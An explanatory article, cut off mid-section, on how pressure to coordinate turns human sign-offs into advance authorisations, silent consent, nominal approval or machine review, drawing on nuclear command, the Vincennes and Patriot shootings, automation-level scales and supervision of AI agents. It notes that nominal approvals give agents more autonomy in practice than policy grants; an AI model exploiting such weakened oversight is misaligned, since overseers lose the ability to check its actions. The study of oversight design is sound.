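# How pressure to keep a team coordinated erodes human approval requirements

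## What an approval requirement is and why coordination strains it

An approval requirement is a rule that a named person must say yes before an action goes ahead; "sign-off" means the same thing. A credit manager has to approve an order from an unknown customer before the warehouse ships it. A supervising electrician has to approve a rewired circuit before anyone switches it on. Rules of this kind tend to lose their effect where people and machines must act in step, because each pending approval holds up everyone whose work depends on it. Sometimes an organisation repeals the rule. Often the rule stays in force while approval comes in advance, or from habit, or from a computer program. The pattern runs from nuclear command in the 1950s through aviation, financial trading, software operations and military targeting to the teams of AI agents of 2026. (An AI agent is a language model that runs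 in a loop: it plans, acts through software tools and observes the result.)

Organisations expect three things from an approver. The approver may catch a mistake that the proposer missed, and is the named person who answers for the decision afterwards. The approver can also refuse a proposal that contains no mistake, as when a commander turns down a strike that is lawful and feasible but unwise. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the expectation that a person will prevent accidental harm comes from aviation, and the expectation that a person will authorise grave actions comes from the debate about autonomous weapons.

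A reviewer can perform one of these functions without another. An official who signs two hundred forms unread still answers for them but will find no errors. A program may find more errors in the forms than an official would, but nobody can discipline it or ask it to resign.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" when the system waits for that person's approval before acting, and "on the loop" when the system acts unless the person, who is watching, stops it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. Their test is whether a decision still comes out when the person contributes nothing. If it does, the person was on the loop rather than in it.

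A widely used scale of automation places approval and veto at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it before the computer acts. Baum and Laux argue that the two levels differ in kind, and the practical consequences support this. If the person doesn't respond because they are busy, absent or confused, the action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

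One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Their definition counts a mandatory sign-off as in the loop however routine it has become, so the definition alone cannot distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves without checking. They add that the position is meaningful only if the person has the capacity, information and authority to use it.

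### Why delay alone is not the trouble

The difference in speed between machines and people, the usual explanation for the loss of approvals, is only part of the cause. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of AI agents already in use, found that 66% of the agents surveyed could take minutes or longer to respond. Only 5 of the 20 cases examined through interviews needed answers in real time. Most of the agents did background work, with nobody waiting for them. These figures cover the agents' own response times, not human approvals, but they suggest that delay often does little harm when little else depends on a prompt answer.

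Delays do more harm when a team has to coordinate its work. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) quotes the computer scientists Malone and Crowston, who defined coordination as "managing interdependencies between activities". They distinguished prerequisites (one activity needs another's output), shared resources, and simultaneity (two activities must happen at related times). An approval requirement adds to all three. Approval is a prerequisite for the action, and the approver is a shared resource because requests queue for their attention. When two actions must happen together, late approval of one spoils both.

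Team size matters less to coordination than one might expect. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harder Than the Task* that many people can work together with little coordination if their activities are largely independent. But a simple job becomes hard when several parties hold the information and somebody else has to approve the result. Their example is working out employees' service dates after a merger.

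The standard account of how work hangs together comes from the sociologist James Thompson, whose *Organizations in Action* appeared in 1967. Interdependence is the degree to which one member's work must wait for or fit with another's, and Thompson distinguished three kinds:

- Pooled: members contribute separately to a common result. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) gives the example of drones that search different regions of a map. Common rules are enough to coordinate them.
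- Sequential: one member's output is the next member's input. The prototype, as Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, note, is the assembly line. It needs a plan or schedule.
- Reciprocal: each member's output comes back as input after passing through the others' hands, as in a surgical team. The members have to adjust to one another as they go.

Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020) explain in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* that each kind takes more communication and more decisions to coordinate than the one before. They also point out that Thompson was writing about whole units, such as plants and branches, and that later authors applied his scheme to small teams.

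In pooled work, withholding approval stops one member. In sequential work it stops everyone downstream, though a planner who knows that approval will be needed can leave time for it. Approval is hardest to fit into reciprocal work, because the members keep changing what they do in response to each other. An action may have changed by the time it is approved, and every adjustment would need a new request. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists Thompson's claim that organisations try to put reciprocally interdependent positions into one group that is local and "conditionally autonomous". Such a group settles its own affairs within limits set by others, which leaves little room for an outsider to approve individual actions.

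Ju (2026), in *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, gives a more formal reason from the theory of distributed computing. Members of a team can work without coordinating and still get a correct result as long as new information never forces anyone to withdraw what they have already done. Coordination becomes necessary when feedback can retract earlier work rather than only add to it. An approver who may really refuse can force such a retraction, so colleagues who start before the answer comes risk having to undo their work. If refusal becomes unthinkable, they can start at once, and the team stops waiting for approval even though the rule requiring it hasn't changed.

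### Who pays for the wait

Suppose a team of four electricians and a supervisor is refitting a building, and the supervisor must approve each circuit before it goes live. The supervisor receives ten requests a day and spends six minutes reviewing each one. One request in 200 is for a circuit with a hidden, dangerous fault, which the supervisor always finds.

If the electricians work in separate wings, only the one who asked has to wait, and the team loses one working hour a day. If all four work on the same circuit, nobody can continue until the supervisor has answered, and the same reviews take up four working hours a day. A fault turns up about once in twenty working days, so the team loses 20 hours for each fault found in the first arrangement and 80 in the second, not counting the supervisor's own time. The supervisor works just as fast and the electricians just as carefully in both,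 so the increase comes only from their interdependence. If an undetected fault would take 60 hours to repair, the check saves time in the first arrangement but loses more than it saves in the second. If the fault would kill someone, the check is worth having in both.

However, the team sees four people standing idle ten times a day, not this sum. In 199 cases out of 200, the outcome is the same as if nobody had checked. In the remaining case, a refusal prevents an accident, but because the accident never happens, the refusal may look like obstruction to the people it holds up.

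The approver and the people who wait also often have different stakes. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, objected that Thompson's scheme ranks kinds of interdependence without measuring them. They proposed an index that runs from 0 (a unit's results depend only on its own actions) to 1 (they depend wholly on another unit's). In their example, a sales manager's reward rises with sales volume, while a credit manager wants to avoid bad debts. On an order from a new customer, the sales manager scores 1 because the credit manager's decision settles the result whatever the sales manager does. They give the credit manager a score of 0.33, though their printed formula gives 0.2 when applied to their numbers. With either score, the pressure to approve comes from the party that cannot act alone and does not bear the bad debt.

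Adding workers makes matters worse. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, to people who work with AI agents. If a share *p* of a job can be divided among *N* agents and the rest has to pass through one person, the job goes faster by a factor of

S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − p). Let approval take a tenth of the time when a single agent does the job. Ten agents then finish about 5.3 times as fast and a hundred agents about 9.2 times as fast, and no number of agents reaches ten. With a hundred agents the approval step fills some 92% of the elapsed time. Anyone looking for a way to speed up the work will look there.

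### When decisions go upward

Approval can help a team coordinate as well as slow it down. In *Organization Design*, the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith (1974) treated referring decisions to a superior as one of the basic ways organisations coordinate. Rules cover the situations somebody foresaw. When an unforeseen one arises, the people involved refer it to a shared superior, who can see both sides and choose an answer that fits.

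The arrangement works while exceptions are rare. Galbraith built on Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human cognition: a manager can take in only so much. As a task grows more uncertain, more exceptions go up. As its parts grow more interdependent, each exception touches more people and takes more information to settle. The simplest queueing model shows how abruptly the trouble comes on. If an approver can handle μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the average time from request to answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours. An approver who needs six minutes per request, and so can handle ten an hour, answers in 12 minutes on average when five arrive and in a full hour when nine do. (The same problem, with machines in place of subordinates, has its own research literature on how many a single person can supervise.)

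Galbraith described several ways an organisation can respond. It can accept slack, such as longer schedules, or invest in information systems that help the people at the top, both of which leave the approver in place. It can also create self-contained groups or let people in different departments settle matters directly with one another, which moves the decision away from the approver. Raveendran and colleagues report that tests of this view of organisations produced mixed results, so it is safer to treat it as a description of a mechanism than as a law.

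Control over a decision can shift from an approver to a subordinate without a formal reassignment. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. It lists overload, urgency and having several superiors among the factors that increase a subordinate's real authority. Tight coordination creates both overload and urgency for an approver.

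### Five forms of erosion

Erosion is the loss of an approval requirement's effect, whether or not the written rule changes. It takes five forms, which often occur together.

The plainest is that the requirement is dropped. An organisation repeals it, or people stop asking and nobody objects.

Approval can also take the form of an advance authorization, in which a person approves a whole class of actions so that no one has to ask each time. Someone can still be accountable, because a named person set the limits. That person can refuse the whole class but not a single case within it. Baum and Laux classify such limits as "anticipatory" oversight and regard it as a different kind of control, one that depends on whether the limits are right. The danger is a case that the person who set the limits did not foresee.

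A third possibility is that the approver's silence counts as consent once a period for objections has passed. How much protection is left depends on how long that period is and whether anyone is paying attention during it.

Nominal approval is harder to see from outside. The system still waits for approval and the approver still gives it, but without properly examining the proposal. The cause can be overload, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong), or approval fatigue (the decline in attention after many repeated requests). *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes that if approvals are a formality, an AI agent has more autonomy in practice than the policy grants it. The paper recommends tracking signs such as how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A low rejection rate proves little by itself,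 since proposers may have learned not to submit bad requests. A better test, which the paper also recommends, is to plant wrong proposals among the real ones and block them before they take effect.

Finally, a program or model, here called a machine reviewer, may allow or block the action in place of a person. This nearly eliminates the wait while keeping the power to block. The machine reviewer may be better or worse than a person at catching errors. It is unclear whether anyone is accountable for its decisions, but if anyone is, it is whoever installed it.

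### Erosion and redesign

Each of these changes can also be a sensible decision. In a deliberate redesign, someone finds out which problems the approval was catching, chooses a substitute, tests it on cases where the right answer is known, and names a person responsible for the result. When a requirement erodes, nobody takes these steps, yet the resulting arrangement can look the same from outside. How a change was made therefore matters as much as what changed.

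Designers of AI agents have proposed criteria for deciding which actions still need human approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending emails, and generally not for reversible ones. It also considers how many outsiders an action affects, how sure the agent is of what the user wants, what the action costs and whether the agent has done it before. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) expected people to move gradually from approving actions ("in the loop") to supervising the system ("on the loop"). One who works with the energy industry wanted people in the loop at the start, with their involvement reduced step by step as confidence grew. It matters a lot whether that confidence comes from tests or merely from a period when nobody looked closely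 and no problems were noticed.

In some settings, no test of the system could replace human approval. The same interviews include a defence project in which national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, whatever the system can do. Approval there exists to keep a human accountable, which a lower error rate cannot do.

In other cases, losing an approval may do no harm. Ju classified 65 common business workflows and found that 48 of them, or 74%, could produce correct results with no coordination beyond, at most, doing things in the right order. The share depends on how the work is divided, and correctness is narrower than safety, but the finding is a reason to doubt that every sign-off is worth the delay. Waiting can also be dangerous. A car that asked its driver's permission for an emergency stop would hit the obstacle before the driver could answer. People can still adjust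 in advance how readily the car brakes.

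## Nuclear weapons and air defence, 1950s to 2003

American presidents have claimed sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons since August 1945. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission, and in 1948 he refused to transfer the weapons to the Pentagon (Burr, 2025). During the 1964 election campaign, President Lyndon Johnson publicly denied that commanders had any advance authority to use nuclear weapons, although he had approved instructions giving them that authority in March. According to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that won release of the documents, Johnson's adviser McGeorge Bundy suggested a public statement on the matter, but Johnson never corrected the record.

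The secret instructions existed because a rule that depends on one person's approval fails when nobody can reach that person. A surprise attack on Washington might kill the president or cut his communications before he could give any orders, leaving bombers, ships and army units around the world waiting. Procedures were slow even in peacetime. In a letter to President Dwight Eisenhower, the Department of Defense (1956) warned that a practice alert in June 1955 had shown that serious delays could arise in moving weapons from civilian to military custody. That transfer was only a preparatory step and did not authorize anyone to use the weapons.

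### Eisenhower's advance authorizations

Eisenhower's solution was to give permission in advance, in stages. According to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, an analysis by the executive secretary of the National Security Council, on 18 April 1956 he authorized the use of nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft over the United States and its coastal air defence zones. On 22 May 1957 he approved a broader authorization that also covered attacks from the sea, attacks by Soviet-bloc or Chinese forces on American forces abroad, and retaliation after a nuclear attack on the continental United States. The new powers had no effect until the State and Defense Departments agreed on detailed instructions and Eisenhower approved them, which took until late 1959.

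The instructions went to a few senior officers, called authorizing commanders. They included the heads of Strategic Air Command (which controlled the long-range bombers), European Command and Atlantic Command, according to Burr (2001), *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, put the total at up to seven. The 1957 authorization let the power pass further down, but not below the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. Eisenhower later insisted that it go no lower than the top commanders without his specific approval.

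Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the head of Strategic Air Command could act on his own authority only when urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the President" or a successor. He had to make sure he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and it lapsed as soon as he could reach the president again. An "attack" meant a major assault, nuclear or not, that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or its major forces. Burr points out that if a conventional invasion of West Germany had overwhelmed American troops, the commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons.

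The limits grew tighter as the risk of general war rose. The National Security Archive's account of the rules under Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson comes to this:

| Situation | What a commander could do without a new order | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threaten the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | Almost automatic |
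| Soviet forces attack American forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces | Every effort to consult the president first, if the command could survive the delay; no automatic attack on Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | Strategic Air Command could strike Soviet territory | Only if the president was out of reach |

Eisenhower worried that the wording might not fit every case. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a December 1958 meeting at which he imagined an enemy submarine firing two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He wondered whether the commander would then decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also recalled the USS *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want turned into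 a major war. His officials replied that separate instructions to each commander would cover such cases. Lay had found similar gaps. For example, a single submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port counted as an attack, and commanders could assume that any unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, even in a Middle Eastern conflict where it might be neither.

The president deliberately redesigned the system to give authorization in advance. He set the limits himself, tested them against awkward cases and wanted every commander briefed on them. More time to decide would not have removed the need for advance authorization, since the president might have been dead. Communications that could survive any attack might have removed it, but Feaver and Geers judge that they would have been prohibitively expensive, if they were possible at all. They also see it as an advantage of advance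 authorization that the orders stay lawful and that the president can take back control once communications are restored. Their main objection is that the commander must hold everything needed to issue a valid order, so he can make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below him.

The arrangement thus relied on commanders to be honest and to understand their limits as the president did. General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command may not have understood them that way. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. Such a pre-emptive strike went beyond the defence and retaliation in Eisenhower's text. Kennedy's advisers wanted to end advance authorization altogether, but *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) reports that Kennedy neither signed new letters nor revoked the old ones, so Eisenhower's carefully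 limited authorization stayed in force by default. It also reports that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, LeMay's successor, Thomas Power, was sure he could launch if he lost contact with the president.

The plan had also grown in scope. Feaver and Geers write that, as of 1968, it provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two, and responding to a conventional attack only with non-nuclear weapons. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the advance authorizations in 1976, but it is not publicly known whether any remain.

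### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the conflict behind these arrangements the "always/never dilemma". Feaver (2017) explained in his US Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that the weapons must always be usable on a valid order, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who thinks otherwise has a reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one demand often make the other harder to meet.

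A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each of two officers has a 90% chance of being alive and in contact when a valid order comes, and a 0.1% chance of wrongly trying to launch, and that the two are independent. If both must agree, the valid order succeeds 81% of the time and a wrongful launch has a chance of one in a million. If either can act alone, the valid order succeeds 99% of the time, but the chance of a wrongful launch rises to about one in 500. (The figures are invented, but the trade-off holds for any such pair.)

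Feaver also warned of a "paradox of control". Tighter restrictions risk leaving subordinates unable to do their jobs, which gives them more reason to find workarounds that their superiors may not know about.

The Soviet Union also feared losing its leaders, but it did not delegate launch authority. According to Blair, it dug deep command bunkers and built a "dead hand" apparatus to automate retaliation. Both countries also prepared to launch on warning, meaning before the enemy's missiles had landed. In the United States, the president still formally had to approve a launch but had less time to decide. Missiles from submarines off the American coast might arrive in six minutes. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the American strategic forces, said in an interview quoted by Blair that planners "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead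 arrived. The president's approval could therefore become a formality. Feaver thought the best reforms were those that gave the president and his advisers longer to deliberate, provided that the weapons stayed usable.

### Permissive action links and the code of zeros

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right number. It enforces an approval requirement physically, because whoever holds the weapon cannot use it unless whoever holds the code agrees. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had its consultants study the idea in 1960 and recommended electronic devices after inspecting NATO bases. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces.

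In a memorandum accompanying the order, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, wrote that he expected the available locks to protect strongly against a single deranged person and to deter troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis. The locks could not guarantee that a weapon would stay useless after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it. He also noted that any level of command could hold the code. If circumstances demanded, headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would then be as ready to use, and as loosely controlled, as one without a lock.

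According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), the armed forces strongly opposed the locks, partly because they resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and partly because they feared the weapons would be less reliable. The generals accepted the locks when they saw that locked weapons could go closer to the front, since Soviet troops who captured one could not use it. Installation was slow, and some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974.

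Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman, the long-range missile kept in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense memorandum *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks until a feasibility study was ready. What happened next is in dispute. Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command installed the locks and then set them all to 00000000. He wrote that the crews' checklist included making sure nobody had dialled in any other digits. He believed the command worried far less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock getting in the way of a wartime order. When he told Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had insisted on the locks, McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

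The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) disputed this using the Air Force's own technical manuals. The 1973 edition gave the code switch setting as 00000000 "under normal conditions", and its launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The 1978 edition added a step for the crew to insert an unlock code. The command's official history for 1977 describes a programme, between the two editions, to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it to crews with the launch order.

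Blair has the stronger case on the main point. If the command had to remove the code from the launch centres in 1977, crews had until then been able to enable their missiles without receiving a code from outside. The passages he quotes show that the control was missing, but they are weaker evidence of motive. The explanation that the command put readiness first rests mainly on his own account. According to that account, the command dropped the requirement in practice while the lock stayed in place and the defense secretary still believed it worked.

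A different check added little delay. From 1977 the unlock code came in the same message as the launch order, so the crew needed only a moment to dial it in. However, a crew cut off from its superiors could no longer enable its missiles. Strategic Air Command made the change because it wanted fewer crews. That meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep, so it needed a substitute for the rule that two people must watch each other. (Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty anyway.) The code replaced part of a human control with a technical one, and in this case it closed a gap that the human control had left open.

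Minuteman also had an arrangement in which silence counted as consent. Blair describes how the two officers in a single launch centre could cast a "vote" to launch their squadron's fifty missiles. The missiles would launch after a delay of at least thirty minutes unless another surviving crew vetoed the launch. The delay gave other crews time to object but still let a lone surviving crew retaliate.

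### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

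Petrov had no authority to launch Soviet missiles, though he is often credited with refusing to. His job was to judge the warning and report it up the chain, and the country's leaders would decide whether to retaliate. He prevented a false report from reaching them with an officer's endorsement. It is unknown whether they would have ordered an attack if he had reported that the warning was real.

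None of the five forms of erosion took hold here. The person whose job was to assess the machine's output did so, and he knew enough about the equipment to doubt it. It also helped that radar would have picked up real missiles some minutes later. Human judgment mattered in the warning chain. Members of Congress have proposed a US law against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but it would not necessarily protect human judgment at that earlier stage.

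### The *Vincennes*, 1988

A ship's captain facing an approaching aircraft has even less time than a head of state. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and some reported it was descending towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers approved the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

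The ship's computerised Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that under stress the crew had interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected. This was close to the opposite of automation bias, since the system's readings pointed to an airliner.

Rogers made a real decision when he approved firing. He assessed the threat from the reports he received, had the crew issue radio warnings that went unanswered, and held fire for a time. His approval failed because his crew's reports were false. He had also told his superior ashore that he intended to fire, and the superior agreed. That second approval was closer to a formality, since it depended on the same reports and could hardly have exposed the mistake.

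Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. A few more minutes would probably have helped, because the aircraft would have kept climbing along its normal route. But waiting could also be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship in the Gulf, the USS *Stark*, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors before the ship fired in its own defence. A better check would have been quick and independent of the crew's spoken reports. The large screens in front of the captain did not show the aircraft's altitude, so he could not easily see that it was climbing. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, had already concluded that it was no threat.

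### The Patriot shootings, 2003

In the Iraq war of 2003, the Patriot system itself misidentified aircraft. Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and can engage them automatically while its operators watch. On 23 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

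The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery was not receiving the aircraft's identification signal and lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The crew accepted the computer's classification and fired in what they believed was self-defence. Humans still formally approved the engagement, but their approval was close to nominal because they had so little information with which to question the computer. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

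In published accounts of the F/A-18 shooting, it is harder to identify a human decision to fire. A commander ordered the launchers made ready, apparently as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready. Choosing that mode had in effect approved firing in advance, so the commander's order triggered it without being meant as permission to shoot. Requiring a separate command to fire would have been a better check than a longer wait.

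In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had prepared for, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even if it made a dangerous mistake only once in a million observations, two million observations would produce two such mistakes on average. The board recommended more operator control, better identification of friendly aircraft and a fuller shared picture of the airspace.

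Automation also had successes. According to the board, Patriot engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight certain hits and one probable. A person who insisted on investigating each track might have let some of them through. The board's findings therefore support different rules for different targets more than slower approval for all of them.

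John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootings for the Army. His 2017 account, *Patriot Wars*, describes operators who spent long periods watching a system that required no action from them, then had seconds to decide whether it was wrong. People are bad at staying alert under those conditions. The crews' training had also emphasised routine drills over recognising the system's mistakes, although testers had seen it misclassify targets long before the war. Hawley doubted that putting a person back at the controls would be enough without much deeper training. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, issued nine years after the shootings, requires human judgment, but such a rule doesn't give operators the expertise to exercise it.

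## How many machines one person can approve for, 1978 to 2013

Engineers had studied jobs like the Patriot crews' since the 1970s. Some of the early work was on remote-controlled undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of what they could safely do, and these vehicles could take over some of their tasks. One experimental system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let an operator teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box, then start the sequence with one button. The operator became a supervisor who gave instructions, watched the result and intervened when necessary.

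Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed this kind of control. Their report is the source of the scale mentioned earlier, on which approval and veto are neighbours. In the wording that later became standard, the ten levels run roughly as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
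| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Engineers call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". At level 5 the machine waits as long as the person takes, so the designer can't know in advance how long the wait will be. At level 6 the designer sets a maximum wait, during which the person can veto the action. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, put this veto period at about 15 seconds for Patriot, much less than the British inquiry's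 figure of about a minute for the crew's decision.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions rather than as opposite ends of a single scale, so a designer can aim for a high degree of both. Other critics of the single scale split the work into stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A computer might do all of the first two and still need approval for the last.

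### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

An approver can stop only the mistakes they recognise. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation deprives its overseer of the practice needed to recognise mistakes. She was writing about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by for trouble. Designers who consider people unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which in practice are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

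Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and will have to take over just when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would never have had.

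Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to step in suddenly must make decisions with very little information.

Experiments on vigilance had also shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone can likewise sign an approval form without taking in what it says.

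Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to a rested and well-practised operator. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, then asks a person to check those decisions, which she called "an impossible task". Nobody can repeat the computer's reasoning at its speed, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. It is unclear why human judgment should be good enough to overrule a decision that it was not good enough to make.

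That goes too far for some kinds of approval, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A supervisor who could not have planned a delivery route can still see that it crosses a closed bridge. The objection is strongest when the approver has to hurry. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it.

She suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practise on a simulator. The computer could use methods and speeds that a person can follow, even where this was less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. She also suggested that the most successful systems may need the most operator training,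 because their operators get so little practice on the job.

Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It added a new irony from cloud computing, where computing power had become so cheap that developers could bypass company procedures, which can make systems less dependable.

### An experiment on taking back control

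Bainbridge argued from industrial practice and other people's studies. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of the argument in an experiment. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. Their control ranged from doing everything themselves, through approving or vetoing the program's decisions, to leaving everything to the program. Then the expert system failed, and they had to carry on without it. The experimenters measured how quickly participants made decisions and how well they noticed what was there, grasped what it meant and anticipated what would happen next, which researchers call "situation awareness".

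Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control participants had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including lapses of vigilance and changes in feedback, and thought the most likely cause was that participants had stopped working the problem out and were passively taking in an answer.

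If they are right, an approval requirement does not by itself keep an approver alert, because someone who reads a recommendation and agrees to it is also taking in an answer. An approver who had to form a view before seeing the machine's would stay more active, but the review would take longer. The experiment supports Bainbridge's point about knowing the current state of things better than her point about lost skill, since skill loss takes much longer to develop than a laboratory task lasts. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether data of this kind can support design decisions for complex workplaces, and whether the levels predict much about how people perform there.

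### The fan-out formula

Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once, has a simple formula, first proposed for robots on the ground:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up. If a drone can fly for nine minutes between interactions and each interaction takes one minute, the fan-out, or number of drones one person can handle, is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The operator gives each drone a minute in turn and returns to the first just as it needs attention.

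This schedule leaves the operator no time to spare. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, an operator would reach that point with seven drones.

Real drones don't need help in a neat rotation, either. Cummings and Mitchell distinguished three kinds of waiting. A drone waits while the operator thinks about its problem, which the interaction time already includes. It may also wait in a queue while the operator deals with another drone, or wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. They added the last two to the formula as waiting time, WT:

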